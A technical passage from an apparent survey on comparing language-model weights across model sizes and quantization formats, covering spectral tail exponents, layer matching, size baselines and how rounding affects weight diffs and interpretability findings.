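FARMS (fixed-aspect-ratio matrix subsampling) corrects for differences in matrix shape by measuring every matrix through windows of the same shape. The analyst chooses a shape, usually a square, and slides the window across the matrix to get several overlapping submatrices. The analyst then computes each submatrix's eigenvalues with an SVD, pools them, and fits one α to the pooled set. The matrices in LLaMA-7B are at least 4,096 wide on their shorter side, and a 4,096-wide square window moves only along the longer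 side.

With FARMS, the layers of the untrained networks had nearly equal α, and widening the networks no longer changed the last layer's α. In a second test, Hu and colleagues trained small networks of different widths to imitate a known rule that depended on a single input direction. α should be lower when the trained weights align more closely with that direction. The correlation between α and alignment was −0.89 with FARMS and −0.51 without it.

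They also used FARMS to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of a language model. AlphaPruning, an existing method, removes more weights from layers with a high α. The table shows the perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) after pruning with SparseGPT, which chooses the individual weights to remove.

| Model | Weights removed | Ordinary α | α from FARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70% | 18.66 | 18.53 |
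| LLaMA-7B | 80% | 96.02 | 79.42 |
| LLaMA-13B | 80% | 47.57 | 41.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 81.30 | 81.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 180.40 | 175.93 |

The best-known result, the drop from 96.02 to 79.42, comes from the best of 16 combinations of window size and number of windows. Fourteen of the 16 beat the ordinary method, and the average over all 16 was about 86.8, so the improvement is real but smaller on average. The improvement also occurs where pruning has already badly damaged the model. These experiments compare layers within one model, so they don't show that FARMS improves comparisons between trained language models of different sizes.

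Each window also misses correlations with weights outside it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that a strong pattern usually covers the whole matrix, so some of it will appear in every window. The pattern is harder to distinguish from noise in small windows, however. If a pattern is spread evenly over a square matrix, its strength in a window is proportional to the window's width, while the strength of random noise is proportional to the square root of the width. A pattern three times as strong as the noise in a 4,096-wide matrix is therefore only about as strong as the noise in a 500-wide window. This may explain why 500-wide windows gave almost no improvement on average in the pruning experiment.

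By the same calculation, patterns of the same relative strength would look weaker in a larger model if the window width stayed fixed, because a 2,000-wide window covers almost half the width of a 4,096-wide matrix but only about an eighth of a 16,384-wide one. Using windows that cover the same fraction of each matrix avoids this.

FARMS also loses some protection against function-preserving changes. The singular values of a submatrix can depend on neuron order and on the rotation of the residual stream, while those of the whole matrix don't. In the extreme case of one-entry windows, the earlier matrix with rows (6, 4) and (8, −3) gives the singular values 6, 4, 8 and 3, but a rotated version with rows (10, 0) and (0, 5) gives 10, 0, 0 and 5. A window that spans the full residual-stream side of an MLP matrix avoids the effect of rotation, but the result still depends on which neurons are adjacent.

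### Matching layers by relative depth

A 32-layer model has no layer 60 to compare with layer 60 of an 80-layer model. The usual solution is to match layers by relative depth, so layer 8 of 32 corresponds to layer 20 of 80. This assumes that both models perform similar computations in the same order, and that extra layers extend every stage equally. Chen and colleagues' Trace score relies on the same assumptions when it stretches one model's profile of norms to the length of the other's.

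*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares activations from 24 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through each model and found, for each text at each layer, the ten other texts with the most similar activations. They then measured how many of these neighbors two layers shared. The method works for models of any width because it compares lists of texts instead of vectors.

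The most similar layers were generally at similar relative depths, which supports the assumption about order. The assumption about equal stretching failed for Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers). Their early layers corresponded almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one. Matching by relative depth would pair Mistral's layer 10 with Llama's layer 25, but a Llama layer near 10 would be a better match. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of every size need a similar number of layers to parse their input, but smaller models can use fewer layers for the more abstract processing that follows.

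Their statistical test doesn't show which of the two rules is right. It compares layer pairs inside a diagonal band with those outside it, and the band widens as the difference in depth grows. For these two models, the band contains 61% of all layer pairs, including both the one-to-one matches and the proportional ones. The significant result for every pair of models therefore supports a shared order of layers but not exact proportionality.

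Similar activations also don't imply similar weights at the matched layers. The residual stream at layer 20 contains contributions from every layer through layer 20, while that layer's weights describe only one of them. The dynamic-programming match that Zhang and colleagues used needs only weights and can match layers at uneven intervals, but this flexibility raises the similarity scores of unrelated models.

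### Depth trends that many models share

If different models have similar trends across depth, an analyst can compare the trends even when the raw values differ. In *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (July 2026), Garbers and Oh looked for such trends in eleven GPT-2-style models. The models differed in language, tokenizer and training text, and came in small, medium and large sizes, which range from about 0.1 to 0.8 billion parameters in OpenAI's original series.

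For each model, they subtracted the average over layers from each layer's value and divided by the standard deviation. The norms of W_O and W_out, the two matrices that write to the residual stream, then rose almost linearly with depth. The effective rank of both matrices fell in the last few layers, so fewer directions carried most of their strength. Trends in the query, key, value and W_in matrices were weaker.

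*Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (Bae, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the norm also rises with depth in larger models. The rank correlation between a layer's depth and its norm was 0.96 in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and 0.94 in one with 6.9 billion.

Normalizing each model separately removes the differences in scale that come with size, but it also removes real differences in how much the layers vary. Three layers with norms of 10, 20 and 30 get the same normalized profile as three with norms of 19, 20 and 21. Garbers and Oh judged the trends from plots rather than with a statistical test, and they limit their conclusions to GPT-2-style models.

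To test whether these trends help a model learn, they then trained a 24-layer model from random starting weights with realistic norms and spectra. It reached a perplexity of 21.93, compared with 21.68 from ordinary starting weights. The realistic spectra gave no clear benefit, and with only one training run per method, the difference is too small to rank the two. A normal depth profile is therefore weak evidence of quality, and two models with similar profiles may have nothing else in common.

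### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are the hardest to compare with ordinary ones. A layer might have 64 small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks four of them for each token. No single expert corresponds to the one MLP in an ordinary model's layer. The order of the experts is also arbitrary, because reordering them together with the router's outputs doesn't change the result.

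Averaging α over the experts, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives one value per layer but hides how much the experts differ. Four experts with α values of 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as four with 2, 2, 4 and 4. The average can also be biased because experts are often narrower than an ordinary MLP, so their matrices have a different shape. In the example with 64 experts, each processes only a sixteenth of the tokens on average, so a difference in α may reflect how much training each expert received.

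Fan and colleagues say their width rule may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which they did not test. Until someone does, it is safer to compare only the attention matrices, which work the same way in models with and without experts. Even this comparison can't separate the effect of the experts from other differences in training.

### Parameter count as a rival predictor

A spectral measure that correlates with quality across models of different sizes may only reflect size. Anyone can read the parameter count from a file's header, so a spectral measure should have to predict quality better than the count does.

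Bae and colleagues made this comparison in October 2026 for 116 models of text, images, sound, proteins and other data, to predict robustness, or how much accuracy falls when the data changes. For example, they trained a simple classifier on an image model's activations for ordinary photographs and then tested it on noisy ones. They divided the models into 15 groups by architecture and training method and chose one spectral measure for each group. The table shows absolute rank correlations with the drop in accuracy. It includes every group in which parameter count did at least as well as the spectral measure.

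| Group | Models | Chosen spectral measure | Parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on captions (CLIP type) | 6 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Vision transformers trained on labels | 7 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Convolutional image networks | 7 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Mamba | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mamba-2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RWKV | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia | 16 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
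| BERT-type language models | 10 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| BERT-type protein models | 11 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Average of all 15 groups | | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Mamba, Mamba-2 and RWKV are language models that carry information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention. Parameter count beat the spectral measure in four groups, tied with it in two and lost to it in nine. Bae and colleagues instead report that the spectral measure matched or beat parameter count in 13 groups. They count both groups of vision transformers in the table as spectral wins because larger models were more robust there, and they had expected the opposite. But the spectral measures were allowed to rise with robustness in some groups and fall in others, so parameter count should be too.

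The spectral averages are also too favorable, because the researchers chose each group's measure using the outcomes it was supposed to predict. A measure unrelated to the outcome has a 1 in 60 chance of ranking five models in perfect order or perfect reverse order. With ten such measures, all independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 15%. When the same measure is used for every group, the best one averages 0.72, barely above parameter count, and the average α reaches only 0.45. The researchers also excluded four models because they broke the pattern in their groups, which makes the remaining correlations look stronger.

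Predictions made in advance are more convincing. Bae and colleagues fixed a measure and its direction before testing 11 models of brain recordings, and the correlation was 0.82. They also correctly predicted which of two protein models and which of two genomic models would be more robust, but a guess would be right half the time. Their labels showed a calibration problem in the protein test, where they had called the more robust model fragile by comparison with older models.

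The evidence for spectral measures is strongest in groups where size predicts little, such as the protein models. Where size predicts well, an analyst needs to compare models of equal size or test whether the spectrum improves on a prediction from size alone. Bae and colleagues' separate correlations don't provide such a test. Mixture-of-experts models complicate the size baseline because they have two parameter counts, the total in the file and the number used on each token.

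### The cost of large matrices

The computation needed for a full SVD of a square matrix grows with the cube of its width, so a 16,384-wide matrix takes about 64 times as much computation as a 4,096-wide one, and 16 times as much memory. Larger models also have more layers. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, while the 8B version has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a full analysis of the larger model takes roughly 250 times as much computation.

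Hu and colleagues' timings fit this rule. LLaMA-13B is 5,120 wide with 40 layers, and LLaMA-7B is 4,096 wide with 32, so the larger model should take about 2.4 times as long to analyze. It took 2.35 times as long. On LLaMA-7B, FARMS with five large windows per matrix took 2.3 times as long as the ordinary analysis, and with 225 smaller windows it took about 50 times as long.

Some shortcuts give exact results. For an attention head of width 128, for example, an analyst can compute the non-zero singular values of W_QK from the two thin matrices W_Q and W_K without building their product. In a model of width 16,384, this takes roughly 16,000 times less work than a full SVD of the product.

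Other shortcuts are approximations. Randomized SVD multiplies a matrix by a few hundred random vectors to find its strongest directions. This is often enough to identify the main changes from fine-tuning, but the method misses the small singular values, which training also shapes. It also can't provide the larger half of the spectrum, which Zhang and colleagues use to estimate α.

Keeping the same number of singular values for every model introduces another size bias. The top 256 are 6.3% of the singular values of a 4,096-wide matrix but only 1.6% of those of a 16,384-wide one. Unless the tail follows an exact power law, these two portions can give different α values even if the spectra have the same shape. Keeping the same percentage removes this bias, but it means keeping 1,024 singular values for the larger matrix, which loses much of the saving.

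## Comparing models stored at different numerical precision

Developers often round a model's weights to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, but only about 39 GB at 4.5 bits. This rounding, called quantization, limits what an analyst can learn from the smaller file.

### From stored codes to weights

BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, stores each weight as a sign, a power of two and seven further bits. This gives 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart.

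Rounding can erase a small update to a BF16 weight. BF16 stores 0.02 as about 0.02002. Adding 0.00005 gives 0.02007, which rounds back to 0.02002. Repeating this update a hundred times would leave the weight unchanged, although adding the same total of 0.005 at once would move it by 41 BF16 values. Training programs usually avoid the problem by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, but a BF16 file contains only the rounded values. Two BF16 files saved in quick succession can therefore have many identical weights even though training changed the 32-bit copy.

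The more precise of the two common FP8 formats has three fraction bits, compared with seven in BF16, so the gaps between neighboring values are 16 times as wide. A 4-bit format has only 16 codes, too few to cover a whole matrix well, so the file also stores a scale for each small block of weights. Suppose a block contains the weights 0.042, −0.011, 0.002 and 0.019, and the codes are whole numbers from −7 to 7. The scale is 0.042/7 = 0.006. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives the codes 7, −2, 0 and 3. Multiplying the codes by the scale gives 0.042, −0.012, 0 and 0.018, which are the weights the model uses.

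NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA, groups weights into blocks of 16. Before scaling, its unevenly spaced values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

| Format | Bits per weight, with scales | Gap between values near 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 0.00012 |
| FP8, three further bits | about 8 | 0.002 with a scale of 1 |
| 4-bit whole numbers, blocks of 128 | about 4.1 | 0.006 if the block's largest weight is 0.042 |
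| NVFP4, blocks of 16 | 4.5 | 0.007 if the block's largest weight is 0.042 |

An analyst has to decode both files before comparing them, because the same code can stand for different values. The code 3 stands for 0.018 in the example, but for 0.18 in a block with a scale of 0.06. One file can also mix formats. The documentation for las7's *weight-inspect* shows a file that is 92% 16-bit and 8% 4-bit.

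### How the rounding came about

Many developers round a model's weights after training, so the rounded weights approximate a more precise original. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds part of a matrix at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to cancel the errors on sample texts.

Other developers train the model for low precision. The forward pass uses rounded weights while training updates a more precise copy, so the model learns to work with the rounded values. The rounded weights are then the intended model, and the more precise copy isn't a better version of it.

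Even with the hidden copy, it may be hard to tell from the weights whether a model was trained for low precision. *Beyond Shadow Weights* (2026) examined where weights lie between the rounding boundaries and found that, after an initial adjustment, such training changed this distribution only modestly.

A low-precision file can also be converted upward, for example from 4-bit to BF16, but this doesn't recover the lost information. A weight that was rounded from 0.019 to 0.018 stays 0.018. Tools that read only the header, such as *weight-inspect*, report the converted file as BF16. The conversion can be detected from the weights, because a block of 128 weights decoded from a 4-bit file has at most 16 different values, whereas an ordinary BF16 block usually has more than 100. Later training or merging can hide this pattern.

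Behavior can also depend on the arithmetic used at run time, which the file does not record. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded only the activations of several models to four bits. Even at the best settings, the models' accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10% to 23% of its original level.

### How strong a pattern must be to survive

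Take a square matrix that is 4,096 wide, and round it with a step of 0.006. Attention matrices in OPT-6.7B, an older open model, have this size, and *Minimizing the Hidden Cost of Scales* (2026) found that the weights in most of its layers closely follow a bell curve. Each rounding error lies between −0.003 and 0.003. If all values in this range are equally likely, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

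0.006 / √12 ≈ 0.0017

This is realistic for simple 4-bit rounding. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) measured an average squared error in Gemma-2-2B that corresponds to an error of about 0.0021 per weight.

If the errors are also independent, they form a random matrix whose largest singular value is about

2 × 0.0017 × √4096 ≈ 0.22

Suppose fine-tuning added a single pair of directions, and the analyst subtracts the exact base weights from the rounded fine-tuned ones. The difference is the added pair plus the rounding errors. According to random matrix theory, the pair stands out in the spectrum only if its strength is more than half of 0.22, or about 0.11. Above this limit, a pair of strength t produces a singular value of about t + 0.0123/t.

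| Strength of the added pair | Largest singular value after rounding | Cosine between the recovered and true directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.22, the same as for errors alone | about 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

A pair just above the limit is detectable, but the direction SVD recovers is partly noise, so projecting that direction into the vocabulary could give misleading words.

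An analyst who already has a candidate pair of directions can detect much weaker changes. Along one fixed pair, independent errors add only about 0.0017, so a change of 0.10 would be almost 60 times as large. SVD can detect only stronger changes because it searches all possible directions and finds those where the errors happen to add up.

*AlphaQ* explains that each additional bit halves the step and divides the variance of the error by four. Going from four bits to eight lowers the limit in this example from 0.11 to about 0.006. At a fixed step, the limit grows with the square root of the matrix's width, so a matrix 16,384 wide has twice the limit of one 4,096 wide.

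### Why real errors are not independent

Each error depends on the weight being rounded. With a step of 0.006, every weight between −0.003 and 0.003 becomes zero, so its error is the weight with the sign reversed. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, this happens to about 12% of them. At two bits, it can happen to nearly all the weights in a model. *Beyond Shadow Weights* estimated that the standard deviation of Qwen-2.5-0.5B's weights is a quarter of a 2-bit step. A grid that includes zero would round about 95% of such weights to zero. The error matrix would then be close to the original matrix with its signs reversed, and would have much the same directions.

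Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, found a similar pattern in activations. They rounded Llama-3.1-8B's weights with GPTQ and compared the main directions of the resulting activation errors with those of the original activations. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.3 at four bits and 0.8 at two bits.

This kind of structure can make errors more harmful. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the residual stream at one layer, then replaced the rounding errors with random noise of the same size. The noise did far less damage to the models' ability to copy and look up items in a text. Giving the real errors random signs also made them less harmful. When they rotated the activations before rounding to spread out unusually large values, the errors behaved much more like noise. The independence calculation is therefore probably a better guide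 for weights that a developer rotated before rounding.

A shared scale also lets one large weight increase the rounding errors of the others in its block. If the earlier block also contained a weight of 0.42, its step would grow from 0.006 to 0.06, and every weight smaller than 0.03 would become zero. *Minimizing the Hidden Cost of Scales* reports such large outliers in LLaMA-1 7B. The strongest singular directions can have a similar effect. When *Metis* (2025) removed the strongest 3% of these directions from a matrix, the remaining entries covered a range 10 to 100 times narrower. The strongest directions therefore largely determine the step, and the resulting rounding errors can hide weaker directions.

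GPTQ correlates the rounding errors so that they cancel on its sample texts. Two rounded files with equally large errors can therefore behave quite differently.

### Tail exponents after rounding

No singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of the error matrix, even if the errors aren't independent. In the worked example, a singular value of 10 can change by at most 2.2%, while one of 0.1 could more than triple. Rounding can therefore cause the largest relative changes in the small singular values, which can affect the estimate of α if it uses a large part of the spectrum.

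Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, derive a similar result. They also predict that rounding increases the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. For example, singular values of 10 and 5 give a stable rank of (100 + 25)/100 = 1.25. In a version of GPT-2 with simulated NVFP4 rounding, the stable rank rose from 2.52 to 2.71.

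This measurement concerned embedding matrices inside the model, not stored weights. It also gives unclear support for the prediction about small singular values. The reported distortion was 0.02 to 0.05 for the largest 30% of singular values and up to 0.18 for the smallest. If these are relative errors, they fit the prediction, but Huang and colleagues say they show that the largest values were distorted most.

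Zhang and colleagues tested how their spectral signatures respond to random noise, but not to quantization. Signatures made from alpha had a similarity of 1.00 with the original at 10% noise and 0.99 at 30%. For signatures made from weighted alpha, similarity fell from 0.99 to 0.87. For comparison, Gemma's 4-bit errors in Duan's study were about 20% as large as the spread of the weights.

The similarity depends only on how the layers rank by α, so α could have changed despite the high scores. Zhang and colleagues found that noise generally raised α while preserving its pattern across depth. A rounded model could therefore have a higher average α than its original and look less well trained, although both went through the same training.

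Files with mixed precision need particular care. *AlphaQ* gives fewer bits to the parts of a model with a high α, so these parts get the largest rounding errors. If rounding also raises α, the differences in α between parts will look larger in the rounded file than in the original.

### Recognizing a rounded copy

Ordinary rounding does little to hide a model's lineage. In Duan's test on Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine between the original and rounded weights was 0.9999 at eight bits and 0.98 at four. Zhang and colleagues found cosines of at most 0.27 between Llama-2-7B and the unrelated models they tested.

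Some tools can still misidentify a rounded copy as a different model. The *weight-inspect* fingerprint includes the number formats, so quantizing a model changes its fingerprint. Chen and colleagues' subspace alignment also gave a 4-bit copy a low score, probably because rounding disturbs the worst-matching directions most.

Rotating a model before rounding causes a more serious mismatch. Sathyanarayanan and Xu note that developers now commonly do this before rounding activations to four bits. If the file stores the rotated weights, their cosine similarity with the original weights can be close to zero even though both files contain nearly the same model. Singular values are more useful here, provided the analyst treats the normalisation gains the same way in both files.

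Some quantized files also leave a few parts of the model unrounded. Duan, for example, rounded the attention and MLP matrices but not the embeddings or normalisation weights. In such a file, the three signals in Cisco's kit that use token embeddings or normalisation gains would not change unless the developer had also rotated the model or folded in the gains.

### Subtracting rounded weights

The difference between a 4-bit fine-tuned model and its 16-bit base contains both the fine-tuning update and rounding errors, and the errors can be larger than the update. In Duan's test, rounding to four bits produced errors of about 20% of the weights' size, while instruction tuning changed the weights by at most about 14% in the models Altaf measured. A tool that measures only the size of the difference could report a rounded copy as more heavily modified than a fine-tuned model.

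Rounding the base model in the same way makes the comparison fairer, but small updates can then disappear. With a step of 0.006, a base weight of 0.0190 and a fine-tuned weight of 0.0195 both get the code 3, so their difference is zero. Rounding can also exaggerate an update when a weight crosses a rounding boundary. If a weight rises from 0.0209 to 0.0211, its code changes from 3 to 4, and an update of 0.0002 looks like one of 0.006.

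Whether the overall update can still be detected after rounding depends on how concentrated it is in a few singular directions. Suppose fine-tuning changes every weight in the 4,096-wide matrix by 0.0002, up or down, in a rank-one pattern. The update's singular value is 0.0002 × 4,096, or about 0.82. If the weights are evenly spread between the rounding boundaries and the scales stay the same, only about one stored code in 30 changes. Rounding then adds noise with a largest singular value of about 0.14, so the update is still clearly visible.

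If the changes are just as large but random, the largest singular value of the update is only about 0.026, and similar rounding noise hides it. Rounding can therefore preserve a simple change, such as a backdoor with a strong pair of directions, while hiding a change spread over many weak directions.

If the scales differ, subtraction can also show a change where the codes are identical. A block's scale depends on its largest weight, so changing that weight can alter the decoded value of every other weight in the block.

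Rounding may undo part of the fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues cite a study, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, in which knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned came back after quantization. This may have happened because unlearning changed most of the weights too little to change their codes. An analyst who examines only the 16-bit file could therefore misjudge what knowledge the 4-bit version retains.

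A separate LoRA adapter stores the update itself, so it avoids the problem unless the publisher merges it into the base before rounding.

### Token tables from rounded heads

Each entry in a token table combines many rounding errors. If the errors are independent and both token vectors have length 1, they change an entry by about 0.0017 in the worked example. In a row of 50,000 tokens, the largest error expected by chance is about four times that, or 0.007. If the highest entry in a row exceeds the others by much more than this, it will probably remain the highest, but tokens with nearly equal entries can change order.

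A real head is more complicated because the file stores W_V and W_O separately, and the errors in one are multiplied by the weights of the other. An analyst can estimate the effect by adding random errors the size of the rounding errors to the decoded weights and rebuilding the table several times. If a MAPS score changes substantially, the rounded file is too imprecise to support it. This check can miss rounding errors that follow the pattern of the weights.

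Value matrices may also need more precision than query and key matrices. Zhou and colleagues studied 2,116 facts that the original Llama-3.1-8B recalled but its 4-bit version did not. The model got 89.7% of them right when they rounded only the query and key matrices, compared with 54.4% when they rounded only the value matrices. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3-8B (71.0% and 69.0%), so this isn't a general rule.

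### Features and circuits after rounding

Duan tested whether the features of a sparse autoencoder still describe a model after its weights are rounded. Duan rounded the weights using one scale for each output of a matrix and left the autoencoder unchanged. A feature counted as surviving if its activity in the rounded model correlated above 0.9 with its activity in the original model on the same text.

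| Bits | Cosine of Gemma's weights with the original | Surviving features, Pythia-70M | Surviving features, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9999 | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 0.9997 | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| 6 | 0.9990 | 62.4% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 0.9956 | 38.0% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 0.9805 | 14.5% | 12.4% |

The weights can therefore look almost identical while most features behave noticeably differently. The share of features that survive depends on the cutoff, which is 0.9 here. For Pythia at six bits, 80% of features survive at a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% at 0.95. Most features that failed at six bits were weakened rather than lost. Features with the highest peak activity usually survived and those with the lowest usually didn't, as expected if rounding adds noise that hides weak signals.

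Duan also reports that rounding Gemma to seven bits improved its perplexity by 5.6%, although almost a fifth of its features no longer met the cutoff. This is weak evidence that perplexity misses damage, because Gemma's perplexity before rounding was 459, compared with about 68 for Pythia-70M, a model about one-thirtieth its size. The two tests used different text lengths and tokenizers, but such a large gap suggests a problem with the Gemma test. With longer passages, Gemma's perplexity was still 46.

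Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, studied neurons in the first, middle and last blocks of several models at 4, 8 and 16 bits. The share of dead neurons, whose activity stayed close to zero throughout the data, hardly changed. In the first block of OPT-6.7B, it was between 23.3% and 23.5% at all three precisions. But in Mistral-7B's first block, the number of neurons with a large influence on predictions fell from 513 at 16 bits to 142 at 4 bits. The same number of neurons may be dead or influential at two precisions without being the same neurons.

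*CircuitKIT* (2026) rounded most weights to three bits and kept 5% of the model at higher precision. It used nine methods to choose that 5%, all based on circuits, the groups of components that perform a task. How faithfully a method's circuit reproduced the model's behavior had little relation to how well the rounded model performed (ρ = 0.23, p = 0.55), but with only nine methods, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

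Zhou and colleagues provide stronger evidence that circuits can survive 4-bit rounding. They examined how models recall facts, such as the capital of a country. When the 4-bit Llama model gave a wrong answer, the correct one usually ranked among its top candidates. They then copied the original model's early-layer activations for the subject of the sentence into the 4-bit model. This made the correct answer much more likely, so the 4-bit model's later steps still worked. Keeping the first two layers at eight bits and amplifying the model's most confident layer recovered 75% of the lost facts.

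At two bits, the same copying had almost no effect. The most active 1% of MLP neurons in the 2-bit model had an overlap of only about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those in the original. Rounding just the first two layers to two bits reduced accuracy to 42% on facts that the 4-bit model had recalled perfectly. A circuit found in the original Llama model is therefore a reasonable starting point for studying the 4-bit version but not the 2-bit one.

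These results seem to conflict with Duan's, in which few features survived rounding to four bits. But Zhou and colleagues used GPTQ, with a separate scale for every 128 weights, on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while Duan used simpler rounding on smaller models. The studies also measured different things, and a model can still recall a fact when many of its features are weaker or noisier. An analyst therefore needs to know how a file was rounded, as well as how many bits it uses, before applying findings from the original model to it.
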